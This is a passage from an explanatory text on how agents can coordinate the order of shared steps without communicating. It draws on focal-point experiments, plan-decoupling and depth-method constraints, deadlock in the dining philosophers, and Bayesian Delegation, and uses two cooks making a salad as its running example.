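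In the first round the two robots can only choose a crate at random, and they meet one time in three. Suppose they miss, with one at crate X and the other at crate Y. They will miss again if both follow the rule "stay where you are", or if both follow "go to your partner's crate", since they would just swap places. But if both follow "go to the crate neither of us chose", they meet at the third crate, which they can now identify without a name because they both know which two were chosen.

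They therefore meet in round one with probability 1/3 and otherwise in round two, so the expected number of rounds is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

Robots that ignored their history and chose at random every time would need three rounds on average to meet, and 13% of the time they would still not have met after five.

The trick fails with only two crates, because after a mismatch there is no third crate for both robots to choose. The best they can do is choose at random again, which takes two rounds on average and never guarantees success. With three crates, the robots are less likely to match on the first attempt, but they finish sooner on average.

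*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) proves that these are the best possible results for two and three options, and finds the best result for every larger number. It assumes that both players follow the same rule and that the rule can't depend on names.

| Crates | Average rounds, choosing at random each time | Average rounds, best rule | Earliest round by which any rule guarantees a match |
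|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | None |
| 5 | 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.67 | None |
| 7 | 7 | 2.71 | 4 |

If the robots always avoid crates already tried, each miss rules out two crates. With an odd number of crates, this eventually leaves only one, so they must meet. With an even number, they can run out of untried crates without meeting. For six or more crates, a different rule is faster on average. After the first miss, each robot tosses a coin each round to choose between its own first crate and its partner's, until they meet. This takes at most three rounds on average, however many crates there are. With seven crates, the robots must choose between this rule and avoiding tried crates, which is slightly slower on average but guarantees a match by round four.

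The coin tosses have to be independent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm warn that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator could swap in step forever. This is a real danger for two copies of the same program, which might otherwise seem like ideal partners. (Symmetry between interchangeable options also causes trouble for agents that learn by training.)

Researchers disagree about whether this shows that rational agents can coordinate without any convention. Goyal and Janssen accept the result for three crates, because there is only one best rule for both robots to find. They object to it when there are two crates and the robots have to keep lifting crates after the first success. Once the robots have met at one crate, "same again" and "now the other one" are equally good rules, and one robot may follow the first while its partner follows the second. Crawford and Haller let players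 use precedent to stay coordinated, but Goyal and Janssen, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, reply that a precedent gives a player a reason to repeat a choice only if that player expects the other to do the same. So the players must already share some convention about how to read the past.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm avoid this problem by ending the game at the first match. They then find a single best rule for every number of crates except four, where there are infinitely many. They argue that rational players should adopt the best rule where it is unique, and agree with Goyal and Janssen that players need a convention where it isn't. Both sides seem right about the games they analyse. The objection may matter little for most practical purposes, because "same again" is such a natural reading of a success, but designers can't assume that two agents from different makers will both read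 it that way.

### What the tables leave out

The salad's three routes are less alike than the crates. If the cooks swapped the words "tomato" and "lettuce", the tomato-first and lettuce-first routes would trade places, but the combine-first route would stay the same. Kuusisto and Rönnholm would count the combine-first route as a focal point, an option that players can identify from the structure of the problem alone. The payoff table doesn't show this difference because it contains only the results. Each cook would still need a reason to think that the other had noticed the difference and would act on it.

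The tables also treat an order as one choice that both cooks make at the same time, whereas real cooks carry out an order step by step. Both cooks can chop first and put off choosing a route. If one of them then plates the tomato in full view, the other can easily decide what to do. In the Hi-Lo game, a cook who knows that the partner is watching can start on the better route and expect the partner to follow, so they don't need team reasoning. When the cooks prefer different routes, whoever moves first gets 10 and the other gets 8.

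Watching each other doesn't help if both cooks commit at once, or if each waits for the other to go first. Agents may also discover a conflict too late to undo it. The robots can walk away from the wrong crate and try again, but the cooks can't take the lettuce back off a second plate.

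## Which orders do people expect each other to choose?

Two cooks who have never met can still choose the same order if something about it stands out to both of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes puzzles he gave to an informal sample of people to see how well they could match their choices without communicating. One of the puzzles is about choosing an order.

Three players each have a different letter, A, B or C. Each writes down all three letters in any order, without communicating. If all three lists are the same, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The rules don't favour any of the six possible lists.

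Most people wrote ABC: 9 of the 12 players with the letter A, 10 of the 12 with B, and 14 of the 16 with C. If we draw one player at random from each group, the chance that all three wrote ABC is

$$\frac{9}{12} \times \frac{10}{12} \times \frac{14}{16} \approx 0.55.$$

Three players who wrote random lists would all agree only 1 time in 36, because the second and third players would each have one chance in six of matching the first.

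The C players did best at this, even though ABC gave them the smallest prize, and they had good reason to accept it. A C player who wrote ABC had a 62.5% chance that the other two had done the same, so the $1 prize was worth about 63 cents on average. A list with C first could pay $3, but to be worth as much, it needed about a 21% chance that both other players would write the same list. The real chance was at most about 4%, because only three A players and two B players wrote anything other than ABC. Self-interest doesn't explain most of the exceptions either, since five of the seven people who departed from ABC chose a list that was worse for themselves.

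Only 40 people took part, so the 55% is a rough figure. If two fewer people in each group had written ABC, the figure would have been 29%. The puzzle is also unusually easy in one respect, because all the participants had known the alphabet since childhood. The steps of a shared task don't usually have such a familiar order.

### Prominent and unique

An option that stands out doesn't help if several others stand out in the same way. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people have parachuted into an area and need to find each other. Both have the same map, but neither knows where the other landed. One version of the map showed a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house, so any two of them would have met. Four people each chose a different crossroads.

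When the map showed many houses and one crossroads, people tended to go to the crossroads. Schelling points out that two people choosing among three equally prominent houses have only one chance in three of meeting, even if houses are the most prominent things on the map. Someone who notices this has a reason to look for a feature that occurs only once, even if it is less striking.

The description "plate one food first" likewise fits two of the salad's routes, so a cook looking for a unique option should combine the foods first, provided the partner is also looking for one.

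Different people see different options as unique. Schelling thinks that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but that only people with mathematical training would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Similarly, two trained chefs may share an idea of the natural way to assemble a salad, but a novice may not share it.

### Guessing what the other person would pick

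Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied how people identify these focal points, using a method that separates what people like from what they expect others to choose. Some participants pick any item they want from a list, then guess what another person picked. Others see the same list and try to choose the same item as a partner. An option has *primary salience* if people tend to pick it when they have no reason to match anyone, and *secondary salience* if people pick it because they expect it to have primary salience for others.

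The method can help distinguish two explanations, level-k reasoning and team reasoning. According to *level-k* theories, people reason a few steps ahead from a simple guess. A level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. If people reason this way, their choices when trying to match a partner should be much like their guesses about what others would pick. If they reason as a team, they should look for a rule that would work well if everyone followed it, such as "choose the odd one out", which can lead to an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

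Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found evidence for both team reasoning and level-k theories. In the Netherlands, they gave people the list Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, in which only Mannheim isn't a capital. 17% guessed that another person would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, which suggests team reasoning. In England, the list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. There, 51% guessed that another person would pick Paris and 61% chose it when trying to match, as level-k theories would predict, even though Calais was the odd one out.

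The two groups saw different lists, so the results don't show that Dutch and English people reason differently. Paris may stand out among capitals more than Berlin or Madrid does. Two cooks can both reason well and still choose differently if one looks for the odd one out and the other for the most famous option.

### A few cents can spoil a focal point

Schelling's players mostly agreed on ABC despite their unequal prizes, but focal points are often much weaker when players prefer to match on different options. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), pairs in Chicago imagined choosing between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building. When matching on either building paid each player $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one match paid $1 more to one player and the other match paid $1 more to the other player, only about 60% chose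 the Sears Tower.

They also ran a version for real money in which the options were X and Y. X was the more prominent label. When the payoffs were unequal, player 2 earned more if both chose X, and player 1 earned more if both chose Y.

| Payoffs for matching | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
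| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In all three unequal games, pairs matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. They matched least often when the difference was 10 cents, because most people in both roles chose their partner's favourite. With larger differences, most people chose their own.

Crawford and colleagues explain this reversal with level-k reasoning. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will instinctively choose X, player 2's favourite, 52% of the time. With a 10-cent difference, player 1 expects 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 from choosing X and 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, from choosing Y, so player 1 chooses X. With a $1 difference, player 1 expects 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 from Y, so player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 faces the same decision with X and Y swapped. If both reason this way, they fail to coordinate in either case, because each chooses the other's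 favourite when the difference is 10 cents and their own when it is $1.

Other experiments suggest that unequal payoffs change how people think about the problem. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, gave players a reason to explain their thinking to team-mates. Team reasoning played an important part when payoffs were equal, while level-k reasoning often led to mismatches when they weren't. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to prevent these mismatches. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people more likely to match on a prominent label when payoffs were equal, but didn't change how often they matched when payoffs were unequal.

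Schelling's own results show signs of the same effect. When people only had to match on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two drawn at random would match about 75% of the time. When heads paid $3 to one player and $2 to the other, and tails paid the reverse, 16 of 22 in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, which gives a 58% chance of a match.

Schelling says only that ABC held up better because the letter problem has a "more compelling structure". One possible reason is that ABC has no obvious alternative. A player who doesn't like heads can only choose tails, and may suspect that the partner is considering tails too. In the letter problem, a player with the letter C who wants to come first must choose between CAB and CBA, and needs both other players to make the same choice.

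If one route makes one of two human cooks walk a little farther, they may therefore be less likely to follow a cue they would otherwise both have used.

### Cues for ordering real work

In most of these experiments, people choose a name, a place or a label. There are several natural cues for the order of practical steps, but little direct evidence.

| Cue | What it suggests for the salad | Evidence that people match on it |
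|---|---|---|
| Order in the recipe | Start with the food the recipe names first | Informal test with names on a ballot |
| Left to right | Start with the food on the left | Informal tests with numbers in a row and squares in a grid |
| Nearest first | Start with the closest food | Plausible only |
| Bottleneck first | Start with the food that takes longest to prepare | Plausible only |

Schelling tested the effect of listed order partly by accident. He asked people to vote for the candidate they thought would win, after a first ballot in which Jones and Robinson had tied with 28 votes each. He expected the tie to make agreement difficult, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, which he attributed to Jones's earlier place on the list. Two voters drawn at random would agree about 80% of the time.

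A recipe that lists every step would give the cooks a complete order to follow. A recipe that only says "tomato and lettuce" would help less. It suggests chopping the tomato first, but four of the salad's eight orders begin that way, and those four cover all three routes, so the cooks could agree on the first step and still disagree about what goes on the plate.

Position also helps people match their choices. When Schelling asked people to choose one of six numbers in a row, 37 of 41 chose one of the first three. When he asked them to choose one of 16 squares in a grid, 24 of 41 chose the one in the upper left corner. Both results fit the habits of people who read English, and people who read from right to left might choose differently. In a kitchen, starting from the left also works only if the cooks see the same side as the left. If they face each other across a counter, they will start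 at opposite ends.

"Nearest first" has a similar weakness, because a different food may be nearest to each cook. This can help with chopping, because the cook near the tomato chops it while the other chops the lettuce. But if each cook then plates the nearest food, they may end up with two plates. "Nearest to the plate" would be a better cue for plating because both cooks would choose the same food.

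Another of Schelling's map puzzles shows that what people know about each other's positions can matter more than distance. One parachutist knew where the other was, but the other didn't know where the first had landed. Most people in the uninformed role stayed where they were, and nearly all of those in the informed role walked the whole way to their partner, because that was the only place where both could expect to meet.

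Unlike the other cues, "bottleneck first" can make the work go better. If the lettuce takes much longer to chop, and the rest of the work has to wait for it, starting with the lettuce gets the salad finished sooner. The cooks' choice then resembles the Hi-Lo game, where people nearly always choose the better option, so they don't have to rely on prominence alone. But they still have to agree on what the bottleneck is, and one may think it's the lettuce while the other thinks it's their only knife.

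Psychologists who study *joint action*, coordinating movements to do something together, have come close to testing these ideas. Schmitz, Vesper and colleagues found in *Co-actors represent the order of each other’s actions* that people acting together keep track of the order of their partner's actions as well as their own. Tracking both orders would make people more likely to notice a mismatch, but the finding doesn't show which order they would choose to begin with.

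An experiment on jumping bears more closely on the bottleneck cue. Vesper, van der Wel, Knoblich and Sebanz (2013) asked pairs who couldn't see or hear each other to jump different distances and land at the same time. The pairs managed it, and the person with the shorter jump came to do more of the adjusting. Similarly, a cook with the easier job might fit it around the other cook's harder one. But this is only indirect support, because the jumpers had to match their timing, not choose which of several steps to do first.

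### When two cues conflict

Suppose the recipe names the tomato first, but the lettuce takes longer to chop. A cook who follows the recipe starts with the tomato, and one who starts with the bottleneck chooses the lettuce. If nine cooks in ten use the same cue, two cooks drawn at random choose the same food 82% of the time, but if only six in ten do, they match 52% of the time. A second cue can therefore make two cooks less likely to match, even if it is a good one.

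Schelling's row of numbers (7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555) contained a conflict of this kind. The 7 came first, but 100 was the only round number, and only slightly more people chose 7 than 100. Two people drawn at random would have chosen the same number less than half the time, well below the rate for the tied candidates, where position was the only obvious difference.

Extra information can also hide a cue that would have worked. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill of $25 without communicating. Most respondents split it in proportion to income, so that one paid $10 and the other $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most respondents in both roles switched to an equal split. A long recipe full of notes about timing, freshness and presentation could have the same effect, though nobody seems to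 have tested this.

The best controlled evidence of a conflict is in Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024). They gave students three names on cards and paid them $5 if they chose the same name as a partner. The students shuffled their cards first, so they couldn't use position on a list as a cue. Each set contained two American presidents and one Chinese city, which made the city the odd one out.

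When the presidents were the obscure James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64% of students chose the city of Tianjin. When they were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22% did, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two presidents. The chance that two students matched fell from 47% to 34%, barely better than choosing at random. When the more famous Shanghai replaced Tianjin alongside Lincoln and Washington, 38% chose it, and students still matched only about a third of the time.

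The students could see which name was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked another group to identify the odd one out, 80% chose Tianjin from the set with Lincoln and Washington. If the students trying to match had chosen the same way, they would have succeeded about 65% of the time. The two famous names seem to have distracted them, and neither of those names stood out from the other.

Two of the salad's three routes are likewise mirror images, plating the tomato first and plating the lettuce first, while the third is to combine the foods first. If neither mirror image is especially familiar, cooks may well settle on combining the foods first. But if both are popular ways to make a salad, the presidents experiment suggests that many cooks would choose between those two and often pick different ones.

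## Can a rule fixed in advance keep agents' orders compatible?

A designer who can't let the cooks talk during the task can still give them a rule before it starts. One of the simplest rules breaks ties between equally good plans. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) describes it for agents that share one reward, as the cooks do. The designer ranks the agents and also ranks the actions. Each agent works out all the best joint plans and favors those in which the top-ranked agent's action ranks highest. If several plans remain, the next agent's action breaks the tie, and so on down the ranking. This is called a *lexicographic* convention because dictionaries order words letter by letter in the same way.

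Suppose cook A ranks above cook B, and the actions rank in this order: chop tomato, chop lettuce, combine, plate tomato, plate lettuce. In an open kitchen with two knives, the best joint plans begin with each cook chopping a different food. A therefore chops the tomato, which ranks highest, and B chops the lettuce, because no best plan has both cooks chopping the tomato. If combining the foods, plating the tomato and plating the lettuce are equally quick next steps, A combines the foods, because combining ranks above plating, and B can predict this.

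For this rule to work, the cooks need the same list of best plans. It can fail if B's estimates make the tomato-first route a second faster and A's don't. They also need the same names for the actions, which the robots with three identical crates didn't have. Each cook has to know its own place in the ranking, because two copies of the same program that both act as cook A will both reach for the tomato. Every cook also has to plan for the whole team, which can take a lot of computing when a task has thousands of valid orders.

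### Social laws

Traffic rules require much less than working out the best joint plan for all the cars on the road. Drivers keep to the same side and otherwise go where they like. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, call such restrictions *social laws*. A social law forbids every agent from taking certain actions in certain situations, so that agents who obey it can plan separately without clashing.

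In one of their examples, the law requires all robots on a grid to keep moving along a single one-way circuit that passes through every square. The robots never collide, but a robot must travel almost the whole circuit to reach the square just behind it, which takes 99 moves on a ten-by-ten grid.

Yadati Narasimha (2013), in *Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling*, applies a law against idleness to the four-step deadlock. Agent 1 has steps m1 and m4, and agent 2 has m2 and m3. Step m1 must come before m2, and m3 before m4. If agent 1 planned to do m4 first, it would have to stand idle until agent 2 had done m3, so the law makes it start with m1. For the same reason, agent 2 must start with m3. The law prevents deadlock in any task where each step either waits for another or has another waiting for it, but not both.

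A social law can also restrict agents for no benefit. Yadati Narasimha gives a case with three agents and six steps whose dependencies can't form a cycle, no matter what the agents plan. The law against idleness still dictates what two of the agents do first.

This law could even do harm in the salad task. Suppose one cook has just plated the tomato and the other is holding chopped lettuce. The second cook ought to wait for the plate, but the law forbids waiting, so they may put the lettuce on another plate. Allowing only one plate in the kitchen would prevent this mistake, but a designer has to foresee each such mistake.

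### Compatible orders are enough

A rule that prevents the four-step deadlock doesn't have to apply to every agent, and the agents can follow different orders as long as those orders are compatible. *Plan decoupling* adds constraints between an agent's own steps before anyone plans, so that any plans the agents then make separately will combine into a workable joint plan. Pijper (2010), in *Coordination for Agents with Freedom of Choice*, points out that plan decoupling, unlike a social law, gives each agent its own constraints.

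Yadati and colleagues illustrate the deadlock with two trucks. Truck 1 drives between towns X and Y, and truck 2 between Y and Z. One package has to go from X to Z and another from Z to X, so both packages change trucks at Y. If each truck plans to collect the other's package before delivering its own, both wait at Y for packages that never arrive.

One constraint is enough to prevent this. Truck 1 must bring its package from X to Y before it takes the other package back, which puts m1 before m4. Truck 2 can then make its two deliveries in either order. If it plans to take the package from X first, it has to wait at Y until truck 1 brings it. The constraint reduces flexibility only slightly, since it rules out one of the task's six valid orders.

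Decoupling works even if the agents have no common goal, as long as they obey their constraints. In *Coordinating Self-Interested Planning Agents*, Buzing, ter Mors and colleagues (2006) study agents that don't cooperate but still have to complete a joint task. Yadati Narasimha's main example is a group of transport companies that carry crude oil from a drilling rig to refineries and bring diesel back. The companies want to keep their plans private. A central plan would need eight constraints, one for each company. Five are enough to rule out deadlock, so three of the companies can carry the oil and the diesel in whichever order suits them.

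Decoupling starts from a fixed set of steps, and each agent already knows which are its own. It therefore can't be used to choose between the salad's three routes. The designer has to pick a route first, and may then need to do nothing else. For example, cook A could chop both foods and pass them over the counter, while cook B combines them, plates them and delivers the salad. B depends on A but A never depends on B, so they can't end up waiting for each other.

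Pijper extends decoupling to steps with more than one possible outcome, which brings it closer to the problem of choosing a route. In his example, one robot footballer takes a corner kick and can send the ball close to the goal or farther away, while its team-mate has to stand in the right place. Fixing the order of their actions doesn't help with this, so they also have to settle on one position before either of them plans.

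### The depth method

Someone still has to find the constraints. The *depth method*, which Scharpff (2010), in *Solving the Plan Coordination Problem*, sets out in detail, always finds enough of them, and does so quickly. A step with no prerequisites has depth 0. Any other step has a depth one greater than its deepest prerequisite:

$$\text{depth}(t) = 1 + \max_{s \prec t} \text{depth}(s),$$

where $s \prec t$ means that $s$ must come before $t$. The depth of a step is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps leading up to it. Each agent must finish all its steps at one depth before it starts any at a greater depth, but can order steps of equal depth as it likes.

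In the four-step task, m1 and m3 have depth 0, while m2 and m4 have depth 1. Agent 1 must therefore do m1 before m4, and agent 2 must do m3 before m2. These two constraints prevent the deadlock, though one would have been enough.

The method always works because the agents' plans can never form a circle in which each step waits for the one before it. Where the task requires one step before another, the later step has the greater depth. Where an agent chooses to put one of its own steps before another, the method requires the later step to have the same depth or a greater one. Depth would therefore never fall on the way round a circle, and since the circle would end where it began, depth couldn't rise either. All the steps would have the same depth, so none of the links between them could come from the task. Only the task links steps of different agents, so the whole circle would have to lie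 within one agent's plan, but no agent makes a plan in which a step has to come before itself.

The method can restrict agents much more than necessary. Scharpff describes a family of tasks in which it removes every choice that could contribute to a deadlock, although a single constraint would be enough. *Plan coordination mechanisms and the price of autonomy* (2008) identifies some kinds of task on which the method does very badly and one on which it restricts agents little more than necessary. According to Yadati and colleagues, it does fairly well on standard test problems about delivering packages.

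Yadati and colleagues avoid some of the waste by first checking which agents depend on which. They draw an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever one of B's steps has to wait for one of A's. If the arrows form no cycles, the agents can't deadlock and need no extra constraints.

If the arrows between agents form circles, it can be enough to constrain a few agents whose removal would break every circle. Each of these agents must do the steps that others are waiting for before the steps that wait for others. This assumes that the task sets no order among any agent's own steps, and that no step both waits for one agent and holds up another. The arrows between the two trucks run both ways, so removing either truck breaks the circle. Only one truck therefore needs a constraint, which is the fewest possible.

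Using the fewest constraints isn't always safe when there is a deadline. Steenhuisen and Witteveen give m1, m2, m3 and m4 durations of 19, 1, 2 and 3 time units. All four must run between times 18 and 42, with a gap of at least one unit before any step that must wait for another. Putting only m1 before m4 still prevents deadlock, but agent 2 may choose to do m2 before m3. Then m1 runs from 18 to 37, m2 from 38 to 39 and m3 from 40 to 42, which leaves no time for m4. Putting only m3 before m2 fails too, because agent 1 can do m4 first and then has too little time left for m1. With both of the depth method's constraints, the agents can finish at 41.

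### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Finding the smallest set of constraints that works is much harder than finding any set that works. Even checking a proposed set is difficult, because a single combination of plans that deadlocks makes the set inadequate, so confirming that it works means ruling out deadlock in every combination. This checking problem is *co-NP-complete*, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in time that grows only as a power of the size of the task.

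Finding the smallest set adds a second layer of search, because we must go through the possible sets and check each against all the plans the agents might make. Steenhuisen and Witteveen report that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, whose solutions are easy to check. Some restrictions on the task make both problems easier.

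| Kind of task | Checking a set of constraints | Finding the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Any task | co-NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of agents below a fixed limit | Quick | NP-complete |
| No constraints among any agent's own steps | Quick | NP-complete |

Probably no quick method can even guarantee staying within a fixed multiple of the smallest number, such as twice as many constraints as necessary. But these results are about the worst cases in large tasks, which small teams may never meet. Scharpff's program found the smallest set within an hour for almost all its test problems, which had up to 50 open choices. An open choice is a pair of one agent's steps that the agent could still put in either order and that could contribute to a deadlock, and the four-step task has two of them.

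The smallest set of constraints also doesn't necessarily leave agents the most freedom, as Scharpff notes. One constraint may rule out many of an agent's plans while two others rule out only a few.

Giving the agents a timetable is computationally much easier. In an example by Steenhuisen and Witteveen, agent 2's step has to wait for agent 1's. If agent 1 has to finish by time 48 and agent 2 can't start before 49, they can plan separately. As long as their clocks agree, agent 2 doesn't have to find out whether agent 1 has finished, which helps when the agents can't see each other. But agent 1 could finish as early as 23, and agent 2 would still have to wait until 49. Steenhuisen and Witteveen believe that timetables generally rule out more plans than necessary.

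### The price of autonomy

Agents that plan separately under fixed constraints can produce a worse joint plan than a central planner would. The *price of autonomy* is the cost of the agents' joint plan divided by the cost of the best possible joint plan. A price of 1 means that the agents' plan is optimal.

The depth method can nearly double the time that two cooks take. Suppose cook A has to peel potatoes for an hour and chop an onion for a minute. Cook B has to spend a minute fetching the onion, and then needs it chopped for a soup that takes an hour. The best plan is for A to wait for the onion, chop it and then peel the potatoes, so that both cooks finish after 62 minutes. But peeling has depth 0 and chopping has depth 1, so the depth method makes A peel all the potatoes first. B can't start the soup until minute 61, and the meal takes 121 minutes. The price of autonomy is 121/62, or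 about 1.95. The delay has no benefit here, because these cooks were never in danger of deadlock.

Two cooks with compatible orders take at most twice as long as the best plan, provided each cook starts every step as soon as possible. At least one cook is then always working, so the meal takes no longer than doing all the steps one after another. Even the best plan takes at least half that long, because at most two steps can happen at once. By the same argument, $n$ agents that each do one step at a time take at most $n$ times as long as the best plan.

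The price of autonomy also depends on what one measures. Pijper compares separate with central planning on a set of package-delivery problems, by the length of the plans and by the time planning programs take to find them. In the two-truck example, suppose truck 1 starts at Y, truck 2 starts at Z, and each trip between neighbouring towns takes an hour. With m1 before m4, truck 1 has to drive to X empty, so the trucks make five trips in total and finish after three hours. Without this constraint, truck 1 could wait at Y for the package from Z and take it along to X, so the trucks would make only four trips but need four hours. The price of autonomy is therefore 1.25 if one counts trips and 1 if one counts hours.

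In this case a designer who wanted to save fuel could instead require truck 2 to do m3 before m2, which also prevents the deadlock and still allows the plan with four trips. Agents that can communicate after planning may also be able to recover some of the lost efficiency. *Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning with an Application in Logistics* (Valk, de Weerdt and Witteveen, 2004) follows decoupling with a second phase in which agents exchange resources to make their separate plans more efficient.

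### Shared tools

The trucks deadlocked because the task required some steps before others. Agents can also deadlock over shared tools, even when the task doesn't require any particular order. If one cook has the only knife and is waiting for the chopping board, while the other has the board and is waiting for the knife, neither can chop. The dining philosophers have the same problem with their forks.

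Edsger Dijkstra, the computer scientist who devised that puzzle in 1965, solved it by numbering the forks and requiring each philosopher to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table, four philosophers reach to the same side first, but the one between forks 5 and 1 reaches the other way. In a circular wait, each philosopher would be holding one fork and waiting for a higher-numbered one held by a neighbour. The numbers would have to rise all the way around the table and still end where they began, which is impossible.

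A fixed order for taking tools works for any number of agents and tools, and no agent has to know what the others are planning. A kitchen, for example, could adopt the rule "knife before board". The rule slows down agents that find out late what they need. A cook who is already using the board and then needs the knife has to give up the board and start again.

The philosophers all follow the same rule, but the numbers on the forks make one of them act differently. Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved in 1981 that without some such difference, no fixed program can guarantee that anyone eats. Suppose the forks have no numbers and all five philosophers run the same program, which makes no random choices. They take turns, each doing one small action per round. They start in the same state, so they all do the same thing in the first round, such as reaching for the left fork. No two reach for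 the same fork, so they all get the same result and end the round in the same state. The same happens in every later round. If one philosopher ever ended a round holding two forks, all five would, which is impossible because there are only five forks.

Random choices solve the problem. In Lehmann and Rabin's method, each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to wait for first. Once they have that fork, they check the other one. If it is free, they take it and eat; otherwise, they put the first fork back and toss again. All five tosses come out the same only one time in 16, so the philosophers soon stop acting alike, and with probability 1 somebody eventually eats. A particular philosopher could still go hungry forever, which Lehmann and Rabin prevent with a longer version of the method.

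A designer who wants two copies of the same program to work together can therefore give the copies different identities, give the tools names that both copies share, or have each copy make random choices independently.

### When plans change or a partner doesn't know the rule

Steenhuisen and Witteveen point out that once agents have their constraints, each can still revise its own plan during the task, or take on other jobs, without telling anyone, as long as it keeps to those constraints. But if the shared task changes, the constraints may no longer be enough. When a customer orders a second dish that makes the cooks depend on each other in new ways, someone has to work out new constraints and get them to the cooks. A social law or a numbering of the tools has an advantage here, because it isn't tied to one dish.

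All these rules can fail when a partner doesn't know them, but some fail more easily than others. The lexicographic convention is fragile because both cooks have to use the same ranking. If they have learned rankings that put different routes first, their choices will never match.

Decoupling can depend much less on every agent knowing the rule. If m1 must come before m4, truck 2 doesn't need to know about the rule, because every order it might choose is safe. The depth method gives each truck a constraint, but either constraint alone would prevent the deadlock, so the method still works if only one truck knows it.

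Suppose each truck has a 10% chance of not knowing its constraint, independently of the other, and that a truck that has no constraint or doesn't know it chooses its order by tossing a coin. If neither truck has a constraint, they deadlock 25% of the time. If only truck 1 has one, they deadlock 2.5% of the time, and if both do, 0.25%. A designer who expects unfamiliar partners may therefore prefer more constraints than the minimum, even though they give the agents less freedom.

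Numbering the forks is less tolerant of an agent who doesn't know the rule. If the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 hasn't heard of the numbering and reaches first to the same side as everyone else, the original deadlock can come back.

An agent that doubts whether its partner knows the rule may do better with a plan that doesn't require their choices to match. In Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, agents consider the chance of a mismatch when they plan, and can choose such a course of action. As with the shared dish in the Stag Hunt, relying on the rule is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to follow it.

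## Can agents settle on an order by watching each other?

Cooks who share no rule can still see each other. If one walks towards the chopped tomato with an empty plate, the other can guess the route before the tomato is on the plate, while there is still time to change plans. Working out which goal would make someone's actions sensible is called *inverse planning*, because it reverses the usual process of working out which actions would achieve a goal.

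Wang and colleagues built a program on this idea for their simulated kitchens and called it *Bayesian Delegation*. Each cook runs its own copy.

### How Bayesian Delegation works

A cook first lists every way to assign the team, including itself, to the sub-tasks that can start now. With two cooks and two open sub-tasks, there are four such *allocations*. The cooks take different sub-tasks in two of them and work together on the same one in the other two. Once the cooks have chopped both foods, three sub-tasks are open, one for each route. That makes nine allocations, only three of which put both cooks on the same route.

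The cook then gives each allocation a *prior* probability, its starting guess before watching anyone. Allocations the team can finish quickly get more weight. The weight is the sum of $1/V$ over the sub-tasks in the allocation, where $V$ is roughly the time a sub-task will take. If the sub-tasks in one allocation need 5 and 10 time steps, its weight is 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.3. If both sub-tasks in another need 10, its weight is 0.2, so the quicker one starts out 1.5 times as probable. Sub-tasks whose preconditions don't yet hold get no weight, but nothing else is ruled out, so one cook plating the tomato while the other plates the lettuce is still possible.

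As the cooks move, each copy updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. If $ta$ is an allocation and $H_{0:T}$ is everything that has happened up to time $T$, then

$$P(ta \mid H_{0:T}) \propto P(ta)\prod_{t=0}^{T} P(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t, ta),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the set of actions that all the cooks took at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen. The last term is the inverse planning. It asks how likely these actions would be if each cook $i$ were working on the sub-task $\mathcal{T}_i$ that the allocation gives it:

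$$P(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t, ta) = \prod_i \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_{\mathcal{T}_i}(s_t, a_i)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_{\mathcal{T}_i}(s_t, a')\right)}.$$

Here $Q$ is a planning program's estimate of how good an action is for a sub-task. The formula is a *softmax*, which makes better actions more likely without assuming that cooks always choose the best one. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the cook expects its partners to choose good actions. At $\beta = 0$, the cook treats their actions as random and learns nothing from them, while at very high values it assumes that they never make a mistake. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.3.

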